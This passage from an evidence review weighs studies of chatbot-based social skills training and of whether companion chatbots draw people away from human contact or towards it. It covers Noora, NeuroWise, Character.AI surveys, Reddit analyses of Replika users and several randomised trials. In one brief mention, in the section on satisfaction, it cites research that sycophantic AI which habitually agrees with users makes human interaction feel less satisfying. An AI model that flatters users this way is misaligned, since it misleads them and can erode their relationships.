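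Japanese researchers have also tried to train how people use their voice and face, which transcripts leave out. *The Validation of Automated Social Skills Training* (2023) tested an animated character called Rei, who follows prepared scripts rather than using a large language model. Rei explains a skill such as turning down a request, acts out a scene with the user and then gives feedback. The system uses a webcam and microphone to score eye contact, facial expression, fluency and similar qualities.

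One group trained with Rei for up to half an hour a week for four weeks, and the other did not. Before and after the four weeks, both groups role-played unfamiliar situations with a psychiatrist, and raters who didn't know who had trained scored the videos. Of 26 recruits, 18 finished, nine in each group. The trained group expressed themselves more clearly than the untrained group, with an effect size of 0.30. This measure differs from the one used so far. It runs from 0 to 1, and by convention 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. The groups did not differ significantly on the other six ratings, which included eye contact and facial expression.

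Trained participants' confidence in their general ability to cope also rose relative to the untrained group's, but half of that gap came from a fall in the untrained group's confidence. Scores on the Liebowitz social anxiety scale did not differ. Participants chose their group based on when they were free, so the groups may have differed from the start. With so few people and so many measures, a couple of positive results could easily be due to chance.

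In a later trial, *Comparing Automated and Human-Led Social Skills Training in Healthy Adults* (2026), Honda, Morimoto and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to human-led training, automated training or no training. Both kinds of training consisted of four weekly 30-minute sessions, and raters again judged role-plays without knowing which group each person was in. The human-led group's facial expression improved by 0.47 points, compared with 0.09 in the untrained group. The automated group showed no significant improvement on any measure, and no group reported feeling less anxious or more socially able.

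The trial doesn't establish that automated training is ineffective. With about 15 people in each group, it could detect only large effects, and healthy adults may have had little to improve. Even the human trainers produced only one significant gain. Still, their advantage was in facial expression, where a person in the room can see the problem and show the client what to do instead. The 2023 system had to infer such problems from video and sound, and its scores matched psychiatrists' ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.53 at best, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

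### Conversation with a live person

Few developers test whether practice carries over to real conversations. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), Lynn Koegel, a clinical professor of psychiatry at Stanford, says that much AI research shows autistic students improving within a program but "doesn't show that it generalizes to real life". Of the few chatbots that have been tested for this, her team's Noora has been tested most thoroughly.

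Noora presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful." The user labels it positive, neutral or negative, then replies by voice or keyboard. A language model classifies the reply as empathetic or not and gives a reason. If the reply isn't empathetic, Noora shows a better one that the researchers wrote beforehand. For example, "Well mine isn't" would fail, while "I'm sorry to hear that, is there anyone you could talk to?" would pass and confetti would appear on the screen.

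In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues compared 15 people who used Noora with 15 on a waiting list. All were autistic, aged 11 to 35, and had trouble giving empathetic replies. The Noora group was asked to practise with ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks, and most did more than that.

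Each participant was tested in a 20-minute video call with a specialist in autism, who made at least five remarks that invited empathy, such as mentioning a bad headache or a good weekend at the beach. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the specialist didn't know which group the participant belonged to. The share of empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group. A randomly chosen Noora user would have improved more than a randomly chosen person from the waiting group about 84% of the time. Koegel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a larger effect than the 0.60 for human-led skills groups, which is measured in standard deviations.

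The Noora trial is the strongest evidence so far that practice with a chatbot can change how someone talks to a person, but it has a serious flaw. Because of a software fault, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw the wrong kind of statement, and the researchers replaced them with ten new recruits. As a result, two-thirds of the Noora group were not randomly assigned. The group also started with lower scores than the waiting-list group, so it had more room to improve.

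The skill is narrow too. "Oh no!" counted as a correct response to someone's bad day, and the specialist's openings closely resembled those in the app. Participants learned to do with a person what they practised with software, but the trial doesn't show that they became better at conversation in general. About a third of them made only small gains, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted beyond the four weeks.

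Participants correctly identified the tone of Noora's statements 93% of the time, so most of them could tell that a stressful job was bad news. They just didn't know what to say about it. Lend an Ear suggests the same, since people who described themselves as highly empathetic scored no better than anyone else. If the difficulty is often in finding the words, a chatbot is reasonably well suited to teaching them.

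### Daily life

A second, small study followed three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, who practised with Noora before or after their shifts three days a week (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Their job coaches chatted with them during the working day and slipped in remarks about things such as a mistake or a heavy workload. One intern responded with empathy about half the time before using Noora and 75% to 100% of the time afterwards. Another rose from about 29% to consistently high scores.

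With only three people, the researchers used a multiple-baseline design, in which each person starts training at a different time. If everyone improves when their own training begins, a shared cause such as settling into the job becomes less likely. The third intern's result is harder to interpret, because he improved markedly only once he could dictate his replies instead of typing them. Another weakness is that the job coaches recorded the results themselves. Even so, these were real remarks during a working day, which is much closer to Owen's canteen than a scheduled video call is.

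The study of Kindling, a simulated dating app, has the longest follow-up but provides the least evidence about the software's effect. Petrova (2026), in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*, reports the study, by the sexologist David Lafortune and colleagues in Montreal. They recruited 32 heterosexual men who had been single for at least a year and were distressed about it. In one session of under two hours, each man chatted with Marie, a character he knew was a computer program. He made small talk for 15 minutes, then talked about his feelings and past relationships for another 15. In the last 15 minutes, Marie made it clear that she wasn't interested.

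One and three months later, the men reported less anxiety, loneliness and sexual distress than before the session. Their hostility, their views on gender roles and their tendency to blame women for their romantic failures had not changed. The study had no control group, and a psychotherapist sat in the room and talked with each man between stages. Talking with the therapist might have helped the men as much without Marie. Like VChatter's students, the men might also have improved somewhat anyway.

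The rejection stage is more interesting because it is unclear whether exposure works with a partner who can't really reject anyone. The men had felt more accepted, attractive and confident during the earlier stages, but these feelings dropped when Marie turned them down, even though they knew that no woman had judged them. Lafortune's team still plans to test whether simulated rejection prepares people for real rejection.

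### The double empathy problem

Noora's score counts only what the autistic person says, and many autistic people think it is a mistake to look for the problem there. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, because each finds it hard to see the other's point of view. He called this the double empathy problem.

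Some evidence supports him. Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroWise*, cite studies in which non-autistic people struggled to read autistic people's intentions, while conversations between two autistic people tended to go smoothly. If autistic people simply lacked social skill, conversations between two of them should be the most difficult. If the difficulty is instead shared, an app that teaches autistic people to sound typical addresses only half of it and leaves all the work to them. *NeuroBridge* (2025) adds that having to adapt to non-autistic norms makes conversation feel inauthentic and mentally exhausting.

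The norms for an empathetic reply are also less settled than a score implies. When Noora mentioned feeling stressed, one participant answered, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora marked this wrong because "me too" moved the focus to the speaker, although the human checkers thought the reply was fine. CARE's guidelines list sharing a similar experience as one way to show empathy, whereas Lend an Ear deducts points for talking about oneself. Noora also praised a reply for including a helpful suggestion, which Lend an Ear might well have penalised as unrequested advice. An autistic person who used all three could reasonably be unsure how non-autistic people want them to respond.

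Koegel and colleagues reply that many autistic people want help with conversation. They say that 51 of the 53 people they asked wanted to improve their socialising, and that the study enrolled only those who had substantial difficulty with empathetic replies. Twenty autistic people had tried Noora beforehand and suggested changes. They also say that they support acceptance and accommodation, and that Noora accepts many different answers.

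That is a good answer to the objection that Noora imposes training on people who don't want it. It doesn't answer Milton's point about where the problem lies, since someone can want to fit in because others won't adapt. But refusing to offer the training on principle would mean overruling autistic people about their own lives. *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024) found a similar disagreement between autistic workers and a professional in the field over advice from language models. The researchers connect this to an older dispute among designers over whether to build what users want or what experts believe is good for them.

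Developers can also train non-autistic people to communicate with autistic people. In NeuroWise, the user chats with Alex, a simulated autistic housemate. Alex expects pizza every Friday, but this Friday the user has brought home strong-smelling Thai food. A bar shows Alex's stress level. When a message raises it, the system explains what Alex may be experiencing and suggests another approach, such as offering choices instead of pressing for an answer.

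Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 30 non-autistic adults to NeuroWise or to the same conversation without the extra help. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with two statements, one of which was that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 points among NeuroWise users and rose by 0.30 in the other group. When each NeuroWise user was compared with each person in the other group, the NeuroWise user's attitude had shifted further away from blaming autistic people in about three-quarters of the pairs.

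The rise in the other group is small and may be due to chance, but it fits what happened to CARE's trainees. Someone left to interpret a difficult conversation alone may draw the wrong lesson. A non-autistic user, for example, could conclude that Alex is the problem.

NeuroWise has yet to show any effect on autistic people. The study used one scene and one session, and measured attitudes within minutes. Language models both played Alex and described what Alex was feeling, so users may have learned to get along with a stereotype. Tang and colleagues say future versions need autistic collaborators and tests with real partners.

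### Beyond skill and fear

All these trials address the first step, whether practice builds skill or lowers fear. None measured whether people then approached others more often. The Noora trial came closest, with a question about confidence in starting a conversation. The number who felt confident or very confident rose from three to six both among the 15 people who used Noora and among the 15 who were waiting.

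Noora's empathy exercises don't teach people to start conversations, so this result doesn't mean the app failed. But it gives no evidence that learning to reply well makes people more ready to start conversations. In the same trial, 11 of the 15 users agreed that they could use their new skills regularly. That is encouraging, but it is a self-assessment, and Lend an Ear shows how unreliable those can be.

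None of the trials tested the third link, whether the resulting contacts go well. In Noora's video calls, the researchers scored the participant's replies, not whether either person enjoyed the conversation. Koegel and colleagues say they did not measure effects on jobs or relationships. The men in the Kindling trial reported less loneliness three months later, but the reported outcomes did not include the number of dates or new friends.

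The only evidence on the last link, a falling need for the tool, is ambiguous. Many of Noora's users asked to keep using it when the trial ended, which its developers take as a sign that they found it useful. They may simply have had more to learn, since the few who had gained little and got another four weeks continued to improve. Koegel told Dolan that her team had not designed Noora as a replacement for a friend. It works from prepared statements, doesn't let users choose the topic and can't hold an open-ended conversation. These restrictions probably make users less likely to grow attached to it or depend on it, but they also make Noora a poor guide to the effects of practising with a companion chatbot that will talk about anything at length.

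Researchers could test the whole chain by extending the design of *Rehearsal* (2023), which studied a system for practising arguments. *Rehearsal* gave 40 people the same training video and list of strategies, and let half of them also practise on simulated conflicts. Everyone then handled a conflict with a researcher without help, and the researcher didn't know how they had trained. This design separates the effect of rehearsal from that of instruction, which neither Lend an Ear nor CARE could do. To cover the remaining links, researchers would also have to follow participants into daily life for several months.

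## Do people who use companion chatbots drift away from others or towards them?

Most people who take up a companion chatbot do it without a coach or a researcher, and some keep talking to it for years. Observational studies survey these people or follow them over time, and examine whether they go on to see more of other people or less, which the practice trials didn't measure. But the users chose the chatbot themselves, and whatever made them choose it may also explain how their social lives turned out.

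### Two chains of prediction

The displacement and stimulation hypotheses both predate today's companion chatbots. Valkenburg and Peter (2007) describe them in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*. The displacement hypothesis holds that time online reduces the time teenagers spend with existing friends, while the stimulation hypothesis holds that going online increases it. Both hypotheses assume that more time together improves friendships, and that better friendships make people more satisfied with their lives.

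Under both hypotheses, then, a chatbot would affect its users' happiness by changing how much they see of other people. A study that finds that chatbot users are unhappy therefore doesn't confirm displacement unless it also finds that they see less of other people, and many studies don't measure that.

### Pittsburgh goes online

In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more began to talk less with their families at home, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet heavily to communicate, and communication usually does people good.

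Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Paradox Revisited*, surveyed 208 of the original participants again and found that the harm had faded. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, report that in the later period heavier use was linked to falling depression and no longer to growing loneliness, though the link with stress remained.

The team also followed 446 people whose households had recently bought a computer or a television. Over a year, those who used the internet more reported larger social circles and slightly more face-to-face contact with family and friends. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online, so most of the time they spent on the internet seems to have come from that. The researchers had hoped to make this a randomised trial by giving half of the computer buyers free internet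 access, but within six months 84% of the other half had got online anyway.

Researchers also disagreed about who would gain. On the "rich get richer" view, sociable people benefit most because they have friends to write to and know how to keep a conversation going. On the "social compensation" view, people who lack company nearby benefit most because they can find it online. In Pittsburgh, extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier, which fits the "rich get richer" view. Valkenburg and Peter (2009), in *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents*, conclude that most studies of teenagers also support that view, although socially anxious teenagers were more likely than others to prefer confiding online. If chatbots follow this pattern, people like Owen will gain the least from them.

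### A person at the other end

By the mid-2000s, studies of teenagers were mostly finding benefits. Valkenburg and Peter surveyed 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17 and separated instant messaging from chatting in public chatrooms, which earlier studies had often combined. Of the respondents, 91% often or always used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, while 37% used chatrooms that way. Instant messaging was associated with more time spent with friends and, through that, with better friendships and greater satisfaction with life. The study found no such effect for chatrooms.

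The link was weak (a correlation of 0.16 between messaging and time with friends), and a single survey can't show what caused it. Popular teenagers may have more people to message. But the contrast between messaging and chatrooms fits Valkenburg and Peter's explanation, in their review, of why the findings changed. In the 1990s most people's friends were not online yet, so time on the internet was usually time away from them, but ten years later people often used the internet to talk to their friends.

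Messaging may have helped because people find it easier to write about their feelings and worries than to say them aloud, and confiding in a friend deepens the friendship. In a year-long study, teenagers who confided more online went on to have better friendships, and this confiding accounted for the whole link between online communication and friendship quality.

Owen can confide in a chatbot just as easily, perhaps more so, but his friends don't get to know him better as a result. Time solved this problem for the internet because he could reach his friends there once they were online. His conversations with Replika won't reach his friends, however many of them install it. The improvement found in internet research is therefore a poor reason to expect the same for chatbots. Stimulation would have to work less directly than it does when he messages his sister, for example by the chatbot giving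 him the confidence to approach someone or suggesting that he ring her.

### Company on Character.AI

In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users to see how well-being varied with the size of people's social networks, how intensively they used chatbots and how much they confided in them. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, 4,664 sessions in all, so the researchers could compare people's descriptions of their use with what they had typed.

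Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship and more willing to confide in the chatbots, but they did not use the chatbots more intensively overall. So isolated people were looking for a particular kind of use, as social compensation would predict.

Chatbot companionship did not appear to make up for having few close ties. People who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on the study's well-being measure than people who came for other reasons, after allowing for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use. The gap was 0.32 points when the researchers classified people by how they described their chatbot. Companionship was also associated with lower well-being in the donated chats. People with few close ties tended to have lower well-being too, and using chatbots for companionship did not detectably weaken that association.

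The findings on intensity are easy to misread. Across the whole sample, heavier users reported higher well-being. The benefit was missing among those who came for companionship, as the study's regression model shows:

| Main reason for use | Change in well-being score for each standard deviation of heavier use |
|---|---|
| Anything other than companionship | +0.30 |
| Companionship | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |

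The well-being gap between the groups was wider at heavier use because heavier use went with higher well-being among the other users but had little relation to it among companionship users. More worryingly, among companionship users, each standard deviation of greater willingness to confide went with a well-being score about 0.30 points lower (0.08 − 0.38). Neither pattern was statistically clear when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions, so both need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

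The results on social networks raise a similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that the well-being advantage of having many close ties was smaller among intensive users, and they suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same coefficient means heavier use went with a larger gain in well-being among people with few close ties (about 0.36 points) than among people with many (about 0.14), which looks more like chatbots compensating for a lack of close ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use by people with small networks went with poor well-being, but this part of the analysis doesn't show that.

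Every participant had used Character.AI for more than a month, so the study can't show how they compare with people who don't use it. Findings from other surveys are mixed. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used them did not directly predict loneliness, but network size, neuroticism and problematic use did help explain it.

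Low well-being may lead people to confide in chatbots, which would help explain the link between the two. In the donated chats, 61% of the conversations in which people revealed the most involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The chatbot is unlikely to have caused all of that distress, and many of these people were probably already in trouble when they went to it to talk.

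### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Suppose that 200 people move to Owen's city and 100 of them are lonely. Forty of the lonely people and ten of the others install a companion app, which has no effect on anyone. In a survey, 80% of the app's users will be lonely, compared with 40% of everyone else (60 out of 150). Loneliness led people to the app, but the app will appear to double the risk of loneliness. This is reverse causation, and a single survey such as Zhang and colleagues' can't rule it out, however large it is.

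Surveying the same people repeatedly helps separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this over 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia took part. Every four months, they were asked how often they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had.

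Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the answer depends on which one you use.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more social use of chatbots later? | Did social use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

On both measures, people who felt lonelier went on to use chatbots more, which supports reverse causation. The measures gave different results on whether chatbot use then made things worse. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that a person's general sense of connection is fairly stable, so she wouldn't expect a chatbot to change it much. Feelings of isolation change more easily.

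That is plausible, so the broader measure may have changed too slowly to show a real effect within four months. However, Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution, and fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four surveys. I think the results lean towards harm, since one measure showed harm and neither showed benefit, but the evidence for harm comes from a single question, which is a rough measure.

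Surveying people repeatedly also doesn't rule out a third cause. If Owen's closest friend gradually stops replying to him, he may turn to the chatbot in March and feel more isolated by July, both because of the lost friendship. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including moves, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. These events did not predict a later rise in chatbot use, but the list would not include a friendship that slowly faded.

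The reported results also cover how connected people felt, but not how much they saw of others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to testing displacement. It surveyed Character.AI users twice and reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being, as the displacement hypothesis describes. But with three variables and only two surveys, at least two of the variables were measured at the same time, so their order is partly an assumption.

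Random assignment deals with both reverse causation and third causes. Randomised trials have had mixed results so far. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on social health, while *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that people socialised more after giving up AI.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

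*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, tried to get closer to cause and effect without assigning anyone to use a chatbot. The researchers looked on the pseudonymous discussion site Reddit for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the app's main forum. They then compared each person's posts across the whole site in the year before they first posted about Replika with those in the year after.

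Researchers could learn little from two years of posts without a comparison group, because social life was changing anyway. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings in which the number of words people spoke each day fell by about 338 every year from 2005 to 2019, before the current chatbots existed. Researchers who only compared before and after could wrongly attribute a trend like that to Replika.

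Yuan and colleagues therefore used three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI at all. They matched 1,984 Replika users with people in each group who had similar posting habits and vocabulary, and whose earlier posts showed signs of distress about as often. Software trained on posts from support forums then estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. If posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group (invented figures), the difference would be 0.6 percentage points.

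In the real data, posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points relative to the three groups, those expressing suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points, and those expressing depression by 1.28 to 1.83 points. The comparison with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users is the most informative because it suggests that the difference isn't only between people who post about chatbots and people who don't.

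Still, much of the gap in loneliness seems to come from changes in the comparison groups. By the study's averages, lonely language hardly changed among Replika users (+0.03) and fell in all three other groups (−0.30 to −0.47). The matching might explain part of this, because ChatGPT users selected for unusually lonely posts would probably have written less lonely ones later anyway, much as VChatter's anxious students might have improved without the software. Or the other groups may really have recovered while Replika users did not, which would be a bad sign for Replika but wouldn't show that it made people lonelier.

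The timing is also a problem, because the study measures change from someone's first post about Replika, and they may have been using it for months by then. In the study's interviews, participants also described turning to companions when they were lonely or had lost someone, and one man had modelled his on a girlfriend who had died. Matching people on a year of posts will hardly pick up a death in the last week of that year, although the death would affect what they wrote over the next year.

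HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a Finnish research institute's copy of the university's announcement, describes the work as "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of its subject, but the paper itself says the study cannot establish true causality. The design is still better than a single survey because it compares each person with their own earlier state. This rules out the influence of lasting differences between people, such as shyness, but not the influence of a crisis that begins around the time someone starts using the chatbot.

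The study offers less evidence about human contact than about distress. Replika users wrote more about relationships afterwards, but some of those posts may have been about the relationship with Replika. On Reddit, they wrote fewer replies to other people per new post than voice assistant users did, but more than people who didn't post about AI. The study didn't record whether Replika users met their friends.

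### Time, motivation and satisfaction

The 18 interviews do cover friends, but the users were recruited mostly through online companion communities. A sample this small and selective can show what happens to some people but not how often. Lost time is only part of what the users describe. A chatbot could displace human contact by taking up time, by making people want company less or by making them enjoy it less, and a study designed to detect one of these effects could easily miss the others.

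The simplest way a chatbot can draw people away from others is by taking up their time. If Owen talks to his chatbot from eight until ten, he can't be at the pub quiz. How much company he loses depends on what he would have been doing instead, as the Pittsburgh families and their televisions showed. Ten minutes at bedtime probably takes no time away from other people. Practical questions can also reduce contact, since a person who asks a chatbot how to fix a centrifuge has one less reason to talk to the colleague at the next bench.

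Chatbots can displace the motivation to see other people in far fewer hours. One participant told Yuan and colleagues, "I feel like Replika is enough for me", and no longer saw the need for friends. The same person had tried to put human company first but kept ending up in bed, alone, chatting to Replika. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in the university's announcement that the chatbot "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which take effort that a chatbot doesn't require. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which she thinks are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. But even a snack that takes two minutes to eat can spoil your appetite for dinner.

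The opposite also happens. Another participant's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so the participant practised what to say on a character who resembled the friend, and found that it helped. Others wanted company but faced other obstacles. One had a chatbot that recommended seeking out more people, "but then there was no one with me". Another tried to introduce people to chatbots and said that they nearly always reacted badly. If users hide the habit or avoid people who disapprove of it, they could lose contact with friends even if the chatbot hasn't replaced those friendships.

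Displacement of satisfaction is the hardest kind to notice because the contact continues. Owen still has lunch with his colleagues, but after a month with a chatbot partner that treats everything he says as interesting, they seem slow and rather critical to him. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report a shift of this kind in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, based on experiments with AI that habitually agrees with its users. A diary of meetings and phone calls wouldn't show this shift, so researchers would have to ask people how much they enjoyed each meeting. To detect a loss of motivation, they would have to ask how much people had wanted to go. A loss of satisfaction could also help explain the split in Folk and Dunn's results, since someone who still has all their friendships but enjoys them less might well report feeling more isolated without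 feeling any less connected overall.

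## What happens when people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot, or to give AI up?

In randomised trials, researchers have compared chatbots with YouTube, Wordle, a diary, a fellow student and sitting alone for 15 minutes. Much of the apparent disagreement between the trials comes from these different comparisons.

### Relief within minutes

Chatbots do best when researchers measure loneliness straight after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited 601 people online and assigned them to spend 15 minutes in different ways. One group chatted with Jessie, a companion chatbot based on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. A second group also chatted with Jessie, but the researchers told them Jessie was a person. The others texted a real stranger, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point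 scale.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Real stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as the stranger did. The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing was nearly 12 points, but about five of those came from the do-nothing group growing lonelier as they sat by themselves. Its advantage over YouTube was less than four points. The drop in loneliness in the YouTube group was small enough to be chance, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot worked better than YouTube, especially with only 54 people in one group and 37 in the other.

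The groups were that small because De Freitas and colleagues analysed only 227 of their recruits. About half had failed a comprehension check, mostly by misreading a question about the survey itself, and the results were similar with them included. The figures for the disguised chatbot are less trustworthy because they cover only the 37% of that group who believed Jessie was a person, and people who are easily convinced may also be easier to comfort than others.

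De Freitas and colleagues ran a second experiment, lasting a week, to find out whether the relief lasts. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to an improved Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The control group only reported how lonely they felt once a day. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group. Average loneliness in the chatbot group fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20.

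The relief doesn't seem to have built up. Chatbot users began each conversation about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Their loneliness scores averaged 36.6 beforehand, while the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups over the week, so the decline can't simply be credited to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring.

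A third experiment tested what about the conversation helps. The researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4: Jessie; a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses; or a limited chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and hardly changed with the limited chatbot. Because all three groups spent 15 minutes typing to a computer, the novelty of doing so can't explain the difference.

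People who had talked to Jessie also felt much more "heard", scoring 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for those who had talked to the assistant. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how capable the chatbot seemed. This doesn't prove that feeling heard made people less lonely, since people who happened to cheer up may have rated the chatbot more kindly, but it is consistent with the difference between the chatbots.

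These experiments are good evidence that a warm chatbot can ease loneliness for a while, but they don't show whether anyone went on to spend more time with other people. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, accepts that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot, but told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard" (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*).

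### After two or three weeks

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University followed people for longer in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or to play the *New York Times*'s word games, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Like Replika, the word games give people something new to do each day, alone, by typing on a screen, so a difference between the groups would probably come from the companionship.

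Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health questionnaire, which asked about friendships, family and belonging. They also did not differ significantly in how much they thought the daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

The trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The result is therefore evidence against large effects in either direction, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm.

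One difference was that the Replika group expressed a stronger desire for connection after one week and again after two, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with just under 1.5 for the word-game group. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. The chatbot might have made people want more company, which could support the stimulation hypothesis. But they might also have been getting too little company, or thinking of Replika when they answered whether they wanted "someone to talk to", support or company at that moment.

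Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people talked to an AI about their lives and feelings, ideally for ten minutes a day, while 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. As in the Replika trial, people reported what they wanted, and researchers would need to count meetings to know whether they acted on it.

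Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a finding about how human the chatbot seemed. They asked participants whether Replika was conscious and whether it could plan or feel pain or love. People who rated it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. Those who had wanted company most at the start tended to see Replika as more human, although the loneliest people did not. The researchers propose that wanting connection leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, which makes their habits with it more likely to carry over to other people.

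There are reasons to doubt the second half of that explanation. Nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as human, so this part of the study has the same weakness as a survey. People who saw it as more human believed more strongly that it had affected them, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were no better or worse. People who attributed some kind of mind to the word games also said the games had affected their social lives more (0.33), so some participants may give high ratings to everything.

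Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people who replied from the Replika group had continued using it, while 40 of the 65 who replied from the word-game group had continued playing. People randomly assigned a companion chatbot seem to find it easy to stop using. That is some reassurance about casual users, but people who download Replika because they have nobody to talk to may be quite different.

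The University of British Columbia trial compared a chatbot with another person over a longer period. Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, one group texted a randomly chosen first-year student every day for two weeks, another chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

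Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media, and by about 2% in each of the other groups. The journal is a useful control because it also gave students a small daily routine and a moment to reflect. Chatting with Sam did no more for loneliness than writing a single sentence in a journal, so the trial provides no evidence that two weeks of simulated friendship reduced it. Chatting with Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than journaling, which is consistent with the short-term relief that De Freitas and colleagues found.

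Sam failed even though students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were writing to Sam or to another student, and even though Sam's replies expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter.

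This is plausible, but the trial can't separate it from the other differences between Sam and a student. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. The paired students had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began, which may have helped them trust each other. By the end, a third of the people in the human group had exchanged contact details. The trial is therefore more a test of introducing two people who may have reason to meet again than a comparison of human and machine words.

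The students also weren't very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Dunn told UBC Psychology that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. She and her colleagues caution that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful.

### Heavy use inside a randomised trial

The largest of these longer trials can't establish that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier, though it is widely cited as evidence for that claim. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial, a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

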